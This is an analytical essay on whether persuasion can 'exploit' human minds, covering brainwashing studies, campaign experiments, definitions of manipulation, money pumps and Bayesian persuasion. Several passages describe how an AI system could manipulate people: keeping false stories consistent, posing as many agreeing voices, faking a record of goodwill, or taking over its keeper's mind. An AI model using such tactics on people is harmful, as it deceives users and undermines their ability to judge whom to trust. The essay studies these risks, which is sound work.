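A prison camp is the best place to look for evidence that speech can take over a mind, because the speaker controls nearly everything else as well. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them from sleeping and made them study communist texts for hours. Americans called the feared result brainwashing. Mercier says it didn't work. He recalled about two Americans going over to the communists, but the actual number who refused to go home when the war ended was 21. That was still fewer than one in 200 of the survivors, since about 4,400 did go home, and most of the 21 later left China.

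The captors were much better at getting prisoners to comply than at changing their beliefs. Many prisoners signed peace petitions, and captured airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs but withdrew their confessions after release. This was a real success, but the captors achieved it mainly by coercion, and little of it lasted once they lost control of the prisoners.

People later used the word "brainwashing" to explain why young people joined religious sects. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended residential workshops that the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, ran in Britain around 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within a couple of years. Since these people were interested enough to attend, the church presumably had even less power over a random passer-by. Mercier adds that converts often join because they like the company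 or the activities, and take on the beliefs later.

He takes a similar view of Nazi propaganda, concluding, according to UnHerd, that most people were not persuaded by it or by Hitler's speeches. This is harder to accept for those who were children at the time. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than older or younger Germans. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had been common beforehand, which supports Mercier's view that propaganda mostly works on people who already half agree. Still, the regime taught these children for years without competing voices, and the results were visible half a century later.

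Advertising is a milder case. strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* cites the merchant John Wanamaker's supposed complaint that half of his advertising money was wasted and he didn't know which half. According to the reviewer, Mercier's answer is "both". A passage in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* shows that Mercier's own position is more careful. He argues that many brands of soda or toothpaste are practically identical, so a small discount or an appealing advert can reasonably settle the choice. The buyer loses nothing by switching, while the company gains a lot. That reviewer accepts this but objects that people who respond to small cues also give others an opportunity to manipulate them. How much that matters depends on whether the same cues also work on more important choices, such as choosing a pension.

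### What election campaigns achieve

*Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of Mercier's book, claims that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion "fail miserably". Elections provide the best test, because campaigns can contact randomly chosen voters and compare them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such field experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

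They found two exceptions. Campaigns could change votes if a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might care. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't just follow their party. This suggests that when campaigns fail, it is often more because voters already have a strong reason to choose one side than because they see through the message.

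Later work has mostly found effects that are small but not always zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect did not vary much with the message, the sender or the viewer's party. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people have exaggerated the effect of AI-generated content on the 2024 elections, partly because audiences are hard to reach and tailoring messages to individual voters adds little.

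Campaigns may be able to get round these limits by testing many advertisements. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed somewhat in how well they worked, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do best. A campaign can therefore get more from its money by testing many versions than by relying on expert judgment. Such testing is a modest form of the search that found KataGo's flaw, but so far it has produced somewhat better advertisements and nothing like the ring attack.

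All of this evidence is about steering, since voting for one candidate instead of another rarely harms the voter. Still, it would be odd if speakers who can hardly change people's votes could easily talk them into giving up their savings.

### "Far more robust than software"

In one forum debate over the software comparison, the original poster claimed that companies and intelligence agencies can stop people from taking an idea seriously by making sure ridiculous people are the ones who voice it. The poster called this weakness a zero-day in the human brain. A critic replied that anyone could have used the same trick at any time in human history, and that people are "far more robust than software". An exploit against an operating system can give an attacker total control, whereas the critic's human equivalent was junk food, which might make someone eat 5% more calories.

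The 5% is probably too low. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 20 volunteers in a clinic and let them eat as much as they liked, for two weeks from a menu of highly processed food and for two weeks from a menu of mostly unprocessed food. The volunteers ate about 500 calories a day more on the processed menu, an increase of roughly 20%. That is still far from total control, so the critic's main point still holds. But a limited effect can do a lot of harm if it lasts for years, as in obesity.

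Another participant answered that most people alive already belong, in effect, to a religion, a political party or a nation, with "no magical backdoor access necessary". Existing methods are enough to ruin lives and to get people to act completely against their own interests. The participant is right that nobody needs a secret flaw in the brain to send people to die for a cause. But religions and nations influence people over a lifetime, through parents, schools, neighbours and sometimes the police, and a speaker with a message has none of these.

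These groups also have a looser hold on their members than the reply implies. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception, but most American Catholics have used it. Many members also get friendship or a sense of purpose from belonging, so it isn't clear that belonging has left them worse off. The reply's more useful point is that there are many degrees of influence between ordinary lobbying and total control. The critic compares only the two ends of that range, and most of the harm that people worry about lies in between.

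### Where the checks are weakest

Mercier accepts that people believe many false things, but he thinks most of these beliefs do the believer little harm. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which people act on, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold just as confidently without acting on them. Someone who saw their boss shredding documents would probably be afraid and keep quiet. But people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to say so loudly, without seeming to fear that an agency they consider all-powerful and murderous will come after them. Mercier concedes that people are less vigilant about beliefs that don't seem to matter.

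However, a listener has to judge whether a belief matters before knowing its consequences. A person may treat an opinion about vaccines as mere talk until their child falls ill. Feedback can also come late, or the speaker can fake it. For years, Bernard Madoff sent his investors statements showing steady gains, and those who asked for money back usually got it, so even investors who took ordinary care kept concluding that he was reliable. Becoming more vigilant after bad experiences gives little protection when the whole loss comes at the end.

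Sperber and colleagues admit that vigilance is also weak against information that spreads through a whole society. If ten friends share a belief because they all read the same post, the belief seems better supported than it is. Reports also become less reliable as people pass them on. If each person in a chain of ten gets the story right 95% of the time, the whole chain gets it right only about 60% of the time, and the last listener can't see how long the chain is. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance here "short-sighted" and say it doesn't stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from taking over whole populations. Science and the courts do better because they have procedures for checking claims that no individual could check alone.

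Groups can also discourage their members from checking claims. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a movement that does not welcome dissenters and makes it hard for even a neutral writer to interview participants. Its members seem to have gone from their usual vigilance to what the essay calls recklessness. A listener in such a group loses the benefit of other people's objections, which Sperber and colleagues consider one of the main protections against bad reasoning.

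These mechanisms evolved among human speakers, who get tired, contradict themselves and can hold only one conversation at a time. An AI system can keep a false story consistent for months, talk to millions of people at once, and pose as many unconnected people who happen to agree. If it really is well informed, listeners who check its competence will correctly find reason to trust it, so they have to rely more on judging its interests. A long record of friendly and useful answers is good evidence of a human friend's goodwill, but a machine can produce one much more easily. This doesn't prove that AI can get past the checks, but it makes their record against human speakers a weaker guide to how well they will work against AI.

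Averages can also hide the people who are easiest to persuade. Suppose a fraudster calls 100,000 people and one in a thousand hands over $20,000. The fraudster collects $2 million from 100 victims, but a field experiment on the same calls would show an effect of a tenth of a percentage point, which most studies could not distinguish from zero. Coppock and his co-authors found little difference in how strongly different groups responded to political advertisements, but they compared broad categories of voters, and a fraudster needs to persuade only a few individuals.

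### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They made the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections, especially when AI is compared with teams of people using simple automated tools. They also criticised existing tests of AI persuasion because participants had too little to lose. In some tests, people only said whether they believed a claim. In others, they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any persuasion.

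A result that refuted the prediction would have to meet these conditions:

- The participants do something, instead of just reporting a new opinion.
- What they do leaves them worse off by their own standards, and similar people whom nobody tried to persuade don't do it.
- Trained human persuaders, ideally in teams and with simple tools, attempt the same task with similar listeners.
- The AI system succeeds more often, by a margin large enough to matter.

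*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, claims that evidence is already falsifying the prediction. It cites a study in which GPT-4, with access to personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But winning a debate changes the loser's opinion without harming them. The reply also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots caused these deaths, they led people to act against their most basic interests, but the cases include no comparison with trained humans. Experiments with real donations are a better test of exploitation because participants give up money, but they may be glad to have given it.

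The decisive test would be to try to talk people into serious harm, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. Researchers will probably have to rely on laboratory experiments with small losses and on records of real frauds.

The prediction also compares AI with trained humans, so we can learn little from it about how vulnerable people are. It would be correct if fraudsters and AI systems could each talk one listener in five out of their savings, even though people would then be easy to exploit. If an AI system succeeded with two listeners in 10,000 and the fraudsters with one, the prediction might be wrong even though almost everyone had resisted.

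## What "exploit" should mean when the target is a person

Suppose a telephone fraudster talks a man out of his pension. The fraudster exploited a weakness in the man's mind if "exploit" covers any influence that leaves someone worse off, but not if the word requires total control, since the man could have hung up at any point and the fraudster has no power over him now. People who disagree about whether to call this an exploit may still agree about everything that happened on the phone.

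Both meanings appear in the debate. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes over its keeper's mind. The forum critic who thought people were more robust than software compared total control of a computer with the effects of junk food. Schneier uses "hack" much more broadly, and by his standard nearly everyone is hacked every day. He counts personalised advertising as a hack. He also counts terrorism, because it convinces people that the threat is bigger than it is.

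People go wrong when they use evidence about one meaning of "exploit" to settle questions about the other. Telephone fraud is common, but this doesn't make the takeover Yudkowsky describes more likely. The Korean War prison camps are evidence against total control, but they don't show that people are safe from telephone fraud.

Philosophers distinguish "global manipulation" from ordinary manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) defines global manipulation as reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, which philosophers usually imagine happening through brain engineering, the supernatural or extreme indoctrination. Ordinary manipulation includes tactics such as guilt trips, flattery and nagging. Few people have explored how the two are related. A workable definition of "exploit" has to include the pension fraud but not every bad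 restaurant recommendation, and it shouldn't build in an assumption about how common exploits are.

### A flaw compared with what?

In computer security, the definition of "exploit" depends on what the programmer meant to build. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien treats a program as an attempt to make a general-purpose computer behave like one particular machine the programmer had in mind. He argues that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been.

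Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password. Anyone who submits the right password gets the secret, and the server then deletes it. The intended machine has what Dullien calls a security property, which is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses should therefore have at most a 1,000 in 4.3 billion chance of getting a particular secret. If an attacker does better than that, the program has failed, regardless of the secret's value.

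A faulty program can also enter a "weird state", one that doesn't correspond to any state of the intended machine. The man who lost his pension was never in a state like that. He believed his bank was calling. A working mind has to be able to believe that, and if the caller had been genuine, the same belief would have saved his money.

Natural selection is a poor stand-in for the designer here, because it favours reproduction. If an exploit were anything that makes the brain do something other than what selection favoured, contraception would count as one, and a swindler who took all of a woman's money but left her pregnant might not have exploited her. That leaves the person's own goals as the standard, and decision theory has a precise account of one way to act against them.

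### Sure losses and best replies

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story set in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. They prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious for only slightly more money. For a similar reason, they prefer the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they also prefer the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays a lot more. The dean notices this and lets the candidate swap each contract for one they prefer, for a bribe of $20 a time. After three swaps the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

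This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The dean doesn't need to lie, because the candidate's circular preferences are enough to make it work.

A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can escape the simplest version, as *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) explains. Suppose only the last swap costs money. The candidate works backwards and sees that, once they held the associate contract, they would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave them with the full professorship minus the bribe, which they like less than the assistant post. So they make the first swap, refuse the second and pay nothing.

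Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a pump that still works against this kind of foresight. The exploiter makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a small sum and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post.

At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant post. They prefer the associate post to that, so they would accept the second offer if they reached it. But they would rather pay a small sum for the full professorship than take the associate post, so they accept the first offer and pay to keep a contract they already had. With enough steps, each costing a cent more than the next, the exploiter can extract a million dollars.

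Both works require that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. That rule excludes nearly all fraud. The retired woman with $100,000 preferred more money to less, so the dean could not have pumped any money out of her. She was in danger because a caller knew his story was false and she didn't.

The money pump is therefore too narrow to define "exploit", but it does provide a clear standard of harm. The candidate ends up with the same contract and $60 less, which is worse by their own preferences, regardless of how anyone else values a professorship. Judging a speaker one step at a time can miss this harm, because each of the dean's trades gave the candidate something they preferred.

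In game theory, exploitability is a matter of degree. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain, beyond the fair value of the game, by making the best reply to it. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, and one plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The other player's best reply is always to play paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. A player who chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of zero.

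This would let the two sides argue about how exploitable a person is instead of what the word means. The ring attack's win rate against KataGo showed the least that the program could be exploited, and a better attacker might win more often. Nobody can work out the best reply to a person, though, because there is no list of everything a speaker could say and the listener changes during the conversation. A speaker's gain can also be much smaller than the listener's loss, as when a prankster ruins someone for fun. And exploitability measures what a listener could lose to the best possible opponent, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular caller exploited anyone.

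### Armstrong's three grades

*Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) lists three things people might mean by an AI hacking a human, ordered by how deep the change goes. The AI might get the person to do one particular thing, by convincing, tricking or forcing them. It might change the person's values, so that they prefer different outcomes. Or it might overwhelm their independence and turn them into what Armstrong calls a "weak subagent" of the AI. The bank fraudster gets the victim to do one thing, a religious sect may change someone's values, and Yudkowsky's dialogue is about something close to a loss of independence.

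Armstrong's readers quickly pointed out that nothing in the list requires the speaker to be a machine. One thought that replacing "AI" with "human" would make the list trivial and a bit silly. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. They don't mind a quiet, rational chat for twenty minutes. They are suspicious of someone raving to a mob, and they call it brainwashing when someone keeps a person awake for twenty days and nights while repeating one message. Armstrong worries that an AI could get the results of the dubious methods through a quiet chat alone.

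A reader asked Armstrong whether effectiveness was the only objection to brainwashing. He said no, but he was fairly sure it mattered. He mentioned conservative parents who panic when their children go to university, more because they expect the children to come back with different values than because of anything taught there.

The grades describe how much a speaker has achieved, but they don't distinguish exploitation from other kinds of influence. A doctor who talks a patient into giving up smoking has also brought about a particular act, and a good school also changes its pupils' values.

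### Trickery, pressure and hidden influence

Philosophers who write about manipulation have tried to explain what makes influence unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He considers charming her, exaggerating the advantages, making her feel guilty or nagging her until she gives in. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

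One answer is that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They accept that it can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Their account fits an advert timed to appear when software detects that someone is feeling low. It doesn't fit nagging well, because a parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone can see what the teenager is doing. Fraud is only partly hidden, since the man with the pension knew that the caller wanted him to move his money but didn't know why.

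On another view, manipulation is trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. For instance, a belief should be true, and fear should match the actual danger. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy, and the bank fraudster uses a false story to cause needless panic. Anne Barnhill added the condition that the person falls short in ways that are typically not in their self-interest.

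Trickery doesn't cover nagging either, and some philosophers treat at least part of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with her. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that the trickery and pressure accounts each identify only some of the clear cases of manipulation.

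In the more recent Mistake Account (2025), Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of causing a mistake. Trickery makes someone adopt a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition of manipulation will work, and that cases of it just resemble each other to varying degrees.

A definition of "exploit" can leave this dispute open, because it doesn't have to cover everything people resent. It can take the false picture of the situation from the trickery account and the harm from Barnhill's condition. It also needs to compare what the person did with what they would otherwise have done. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) includes something similar, describing manipulation as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do.

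### A definition for people who act for reasons

The rough idea of an exploit, convincing someone that a harmful act serves their goals, can be written out as four conditions on a speaker and an agent:

1. Without the message, the agent does A.
2. After the message, the agent does B, because it now expects B to serve its goals better than A.
3. By the facts, B serves those goals worse than A.
4. The speaker chose the message for its effect, not its truth.

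Suppose a man has $50,000 in a savings account that will grow to $52,000 in a year. A salesman calls to offer him a bond that will supposedly turn the $50,000 into $56,000 in that year. The bond is a fraud, and buyers get back $5,000.

Before the call, the man would have given an unknown bond a 30% chance of being genuine. Its expected value to him would have been 0.3 × $56,000 + 0.7 × $5,000 = $20,300, so he would have left his money where it was. The salesman's smart brochure and good manner raise the man's probability to 95% by the end of the call. The expected value is then 0.95 × $56,000 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $53,450, which is more than the $52,000 he would have by leaving his money alone, so he buys. The bond is fake, and he ends the year with $5,000 instead of $52,000, so the call has cost him $47,000.

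All four conditions hold. Like the caller who spoke to the retired woman, the salesman changed only a probability and left the goal alone. He had to convince the buyer that the probability was above about 92%, because buying doesn't make sense below that. In general, the more a listener stands to lose compared with what they could gain, the more certain the speaker has to make them.

When luck is involved, "by the facts" in the third condition should refer to the real chances at the time of the choice, not how things turned out. Suppose a speaker persuades someone to put $10,000 on red at an American roulette table by claiming that red is due. Red wins on 18 of the 38 numbers and pays back $20,000, so the bet is worth about $9,474, and the listener loses about $526 on average. If red comes up, the listener gains $10,000, but it would be strange to say that the win means the speaker didn't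 exploit them.

### Honest mistakes, selected facts and threats

Suppose that a financial adviser studies a bond carefully and recommends it in good faith, but misses the sign that the company is about to collapse. The client loses as much as the salesman's victim did. The fourth condition is meant to protect the adviser, but it doesn't quite do so, because he too chose his words to get the client to buy. Unlike the salesman, though, he would have said something different if he had known that the bond was bad. The condition should therefore require that the speaker would have sent the message even knowing that B would serve the listener worse.

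Philosophers disagree about whose standard matters here. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that, on the most influential account, the influencer gets people to violate what the influencer thinks are the norms, but it argues that this account "fails where it matters most". Others hold that the person's state of mind must actually be faulty. The four conditions use both standards, because the real chances determine whether the listener lost out and the speaker's attitude determines whether it was an exploit.

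This condition correctly counts a seller as exploitative if he never checks whether a bond is sound because he is paid on commission, since he would have recommended it either way. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, which centres on a speaker's disregard for whether a method reveals real reasons to the listener, would also count him as a manipulator. A company that tries a thousand versions of an advert and keeps the one that sells best can meet the condition even if nobody there believes anything false. But a sincere crank who recommends a useless cure, and who would stop if he knew better, has not exploited his patients, even if some of them die. They were victims of his mistake, and the law can still punish him for it.

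Selected true facts are a harder test for the original wording. The salesman could truthfully say that the bond has paid on time for three years and that hundreds of customers have reinvested, but leave out that the payments come from new customers' money. If "not its truth" only requires true sentences, neither he nor a prosecutor who presents only the genuine evidence that points to guilt has exploited anyone. Under the repaired wording, the salesman has exploited the buyer, because he chose those facts knowing what they would lead the buyer to believe.

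Not every choice of wording is suspect. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of such framing point out that a surgeon has to put one of the figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other and one man uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse using it on purpose. Under the definition, exploitation also depends on whether the patient would be better off with the operation, by her own goals. If she needs it, the surgeon hasn't exploited her, though he may have manipulated her.

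A robber who says "your money or your life" gets the victim to do something they would not otherwise have done. But if the gun is real, handing over $200 serves the victim's goals better than refusing, so the third condition fails and the case is coercion. That verdict is correct, but reaching it requires including the gun in the comparison between A and B. Comparing handing over the money with an ordinary walk home would give the wrong answer. If the gun is a toy and the robber would have run away, refusing would have been better, so the robbery is an exploit as well as coercion. The same is true when a caller threatens an arrest that nobody is going to make.

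Nagging and temptation mostly fall outside the definition. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace gets what they wanted. A gambler who knows he should go home, but stays because the casino keeps bringing him free drinks, is acting against his own judgement without anyone having convinced him of anything. Noggle's Mistake Account would count this as manipulation, and a casino can ruin people this way. But the comparison with software was supposed to show that a message could make a person believe they should do something harmful. Temptation is an older problem, and including it would make "exploit" too broad to test.

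By contrast, the definition excludes a seizure set off by a flashing image. In 2016 a man sent such an image over Twitter to the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, and Eichenwald had a seizure. This doesn't meet the definition because a seizure isn't an act and Eichenwald didn't expect it to serve any of his goals. A security engineer would call the image an exploit, and that use is fine, but the image, like a punch, has no bearing on what a speaker can do by persuasion.

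### Changed goals and other people's losses

A woman joins a sect, gives it $30,000 and says a year later that she has never been happier. She is much worse off by her old goals, which included buying a flat, but by her new goals she has spent the money well. The original definition doesn't specify which goals to use when judging whether she was exploited. Money pumps don't settle this either, because the theory behind them assumes that preferences stay fixed.

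We can't judge whether persuasion harmed someone by their new goals alone or their old goals alone. A completely successful indoctrinator leaves a person who approves of everything that happened, so judging by the new goals would make the most thorough control harmless. Judging by the old goals would count every sincere change of mind about what matters as a harm, including when students' values change at university.

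*Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a test of the influence process, as part of an argument about AI systems that learn what people want. The process is honest if the person's final values don't depend sensitively on what the influencer originally wanted. At a good university, students of the same lecturer end up with all sorts of opinions, including many the lecturer would disagree with. But if the woman would have given her $30,000 for a boat had the sect's leader decided that God wanted one, her values are following his.

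The same essay points out that the test fails when an influencer turns someone into a yes-man who agrees to anything. Influencers with very different aims would all find a yes-man useful, so the result hardly depends on who did the influencing, and the influence passes the test. This case is close to Armstrong's third grade, lost independence, and it needs a separate check, such as whether the woman can still say no to the leader.

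The best repair is probably to judge her acts leading up to the change by the goals she had before the speaker began to influence her. If a recruiter invited her to a free hiking weekend and hid its purpose, and she would have stayed at home had she known, he exploited her in getting her there. Changing her values afterwards may be worse, but it is different, and calling it a change of values keeps it from being mistaken for evidence that speech can make people act against the goals they have.

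Under this definition, a person can be exploited even when the damage falls on others. The Arup employee who wired the firm's money to fraudsters lost nothing personally, but he presumably wanted to do his job properly and protect the firm. The transfers served those goals very badly, so he counts as exploited. This only works if a person's goals include everything they care about, not just their own comfort.

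By contrast, a hired killer who gets his fee and is never caught has achieved his goals, however horrible they are. The person who hired him hasn't exploited him, and the victim was murdered rather than exploited. Whether a young man was exploited when he plants a bomb because a recruiter invented a massacre of his people depends on what he wanted. If he wanted to protect them and the bomb does nothing to help, the recruiter exploited him. If he just hated the people he attacked and the recruiter gave him an address, the recruiter was his accomplice. The definition shouldn't count harm to people the agent doesn't care about, since that would make every successful recruitment for a bad cause an exploit. It therefore leaves out some dangerous speakers. The public has as much to fear from a speaker who finds willing killers as from one who deceives reluctant ones, so a speaker's dangerousness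 should be measured separately from how exploitable their listeners are.

The benevolent trick is easier to classify. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving invents a story that keeps her away. He has deceived her, and many philosophers would say that he wronged her a little even if he was right to do it. He hasn't exploited her, because staying away serves her own goals better. This judgment depends on her goals, not Irving's opinion of what is good for her. A son who tricks his father out of the car keys "for his own good" may want the car for himself, or he may be protecting his father's life.

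With these repairs, the conditions read:

1. Without the speaker's messages, the agent would have done A.
2. Because of them, it does B, expecting B to serve its goals better.
3. Given the real chances and any real threats, B serves worse the goals that the agent had before the speaker began, counting everything it cared about.
4. The speaker would have sent the messages even knowing this.

### Beliefs that a speaker can instil regardless

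These conditions are often hard to apply to a single conversation, because nobody knows what the listener would otherwise have done or what the speaker would otherwise have said. Armstrong suggested testing the circumstances of the conversation instead. If a speaker can convince any human of any belief under certain circumstances, such as an hour's conversation by text, then those circumstances don't limit the speaker's power, and beliefs that people form under them are unlikely to track the truth.

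Suppose half of all bonds are sound, and a seller can convince 95% of listeners that a bond is sound whether it is or not. Exactly half of the people he convinces hold a bad bond, so their being convinced is no evidence that their bond is sound. A weaker seller convinces 90% of listeners when the bond is sound but only 20% when it isn't, because listeners ask awkward questions about bad bonds. About 82% of the people he convinces hold a sound one.

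Nobody has found a condition under which a speaker can instil any belief in anyone, and the Korean prison camps fell far short of that. But researchers can run a weaker form of the test in an ordinary experiment, by tossing a coin to decide which side of a question a speaker must argue and seeing if listeners come to believe either side equally readily. If they do, being convinced is no reason to think the speaker was right, even though half of the listeners will have been convinced of the correct side.

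Armstrong calls his test sufficient but not necessary, so a condition that doesn't meet it may still be objectionable. For example, a fortune-teller may be able to convince her clients of good news but not that they are dull and will die poor. She can't make them believe just anything, so she doesn't meet the test, but her clients still shouldn't rely on what she tells them.

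## What even a perfect reasoner can be led to do

None of the four conditions for an exploit requires the listener to reason badly. The man who bought the fraudulent bond did his sums correctly and still lost $47,000, because he overestimated the chance that it was genuine. He may have made his mistake earlier, when deciding how far to trust the salesman. Economists and philosophers study what a speaker could do to someone who never makes such mistakes by imagining an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. She starts with a probability for each possibility, called her prior. After each message, she raises or lowers it by comparing how likely the message was if the possibility is true with how likely it was if not.

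### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

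The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He has to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows what he chose and why. If he chooses a perfectly accurate investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But he can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

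- 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them;
- 70 are innocent, and the investigation incriminates 30 of them and clears 40.

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

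The prosecutor can't get more than 60%, because an ideal reasoner's beliefs after a message must average out to her prior, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). His highest possible conviction rate is the prior divided by the probability the judge requires, or 0.3 / 0.5. The same limit would have protected most people in the position of the man with the bond. That man started at 30% and needed about 92% to buy, so a salesman bound by the prosecutor's rules could have sold to at most about 33 such buyers in 100. If 30% of the bonds were genuine, about 30 of those 33 buyers would have got a genuine one.

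The judge is no worse off for listening to the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, also 70 in total. The prosecutor has steered her without harming her by her own standards, so he hasn't exploited her. But he has harmed the 30 innocent people she convicts, who would have gone free if he had said nothing.

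The prosecutor also has to know how sure of guilt the judge must be to convict. If she required a 60% probability, she would acquit everyone after this investigation, and he would have done better with an accurate one. Robertson studies a judge who feels the loss from a wrongful conviction more strongly than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain even if this aversion is extreme, but not if he underestimates it.

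In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor also doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40%. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the share who are guilty could be as low as 20%, with half of the convicted defendants innocent and every acquittal correct. It could also be nearly 70%, with every conviction correct and almost half of the acquitted defendants guilty. An investigation that works well at one end of that range can fail badly at the other.

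### Why free information should not hurt

The judge broke even. She could not have expected to do worse, because an ideal reasoner never lowers her expected value by getting free information before she decides, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

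For the retired woman who is 90% sure of the caller's story, moving her money at once has an expected value of $90,000. If she rings her bank first and learns the truth, she keeps all $100,000 either way, so checking with the bank is worth $10,000 to her.

The general proof compares the same two ways of choosing. For each possible result k and each act j, let f(k, j) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected value of the act given that result. Then:

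Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j)

On the left, she picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could ignore the result and do what she would have done without it. It is larger if some result would make her choose differently and do better.

The theorem is about what she can expect, using her own probabilities. A true fact can still mislead her on a particular day, and if her prior is badly wrong, she may lose by listening much more often than she expects. The proof also needs several assumptions, many of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out:

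- The information costs nothing. A fraudster's false urgency attacks this assumption by making a call to the bank seem expensive.
- Getting the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms describes a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has the similar case of a reader who learns who the villain is and no longer enjoys the crime novel.
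- She will update correctly and choose the best act afterwards, and she knows this. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he learns would do better not to look.
- Nobody has arranged the rewards around whether she looks. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window. On one standard theory of choice, looking lowers the chooser's expected winnings from $1 to 50 cents.
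- Her beliefs are exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem fails for a reasoner with only a rough range of probabilities, given the existing theories of how she should choose.
- She interprets her evidence correctly. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, considers someone who is 99% sure that a wall is red but knows it might be white under red light. The wall will look red either way. If looking makes her certain that it is red, she may accept a bet that she was right to refuse before.

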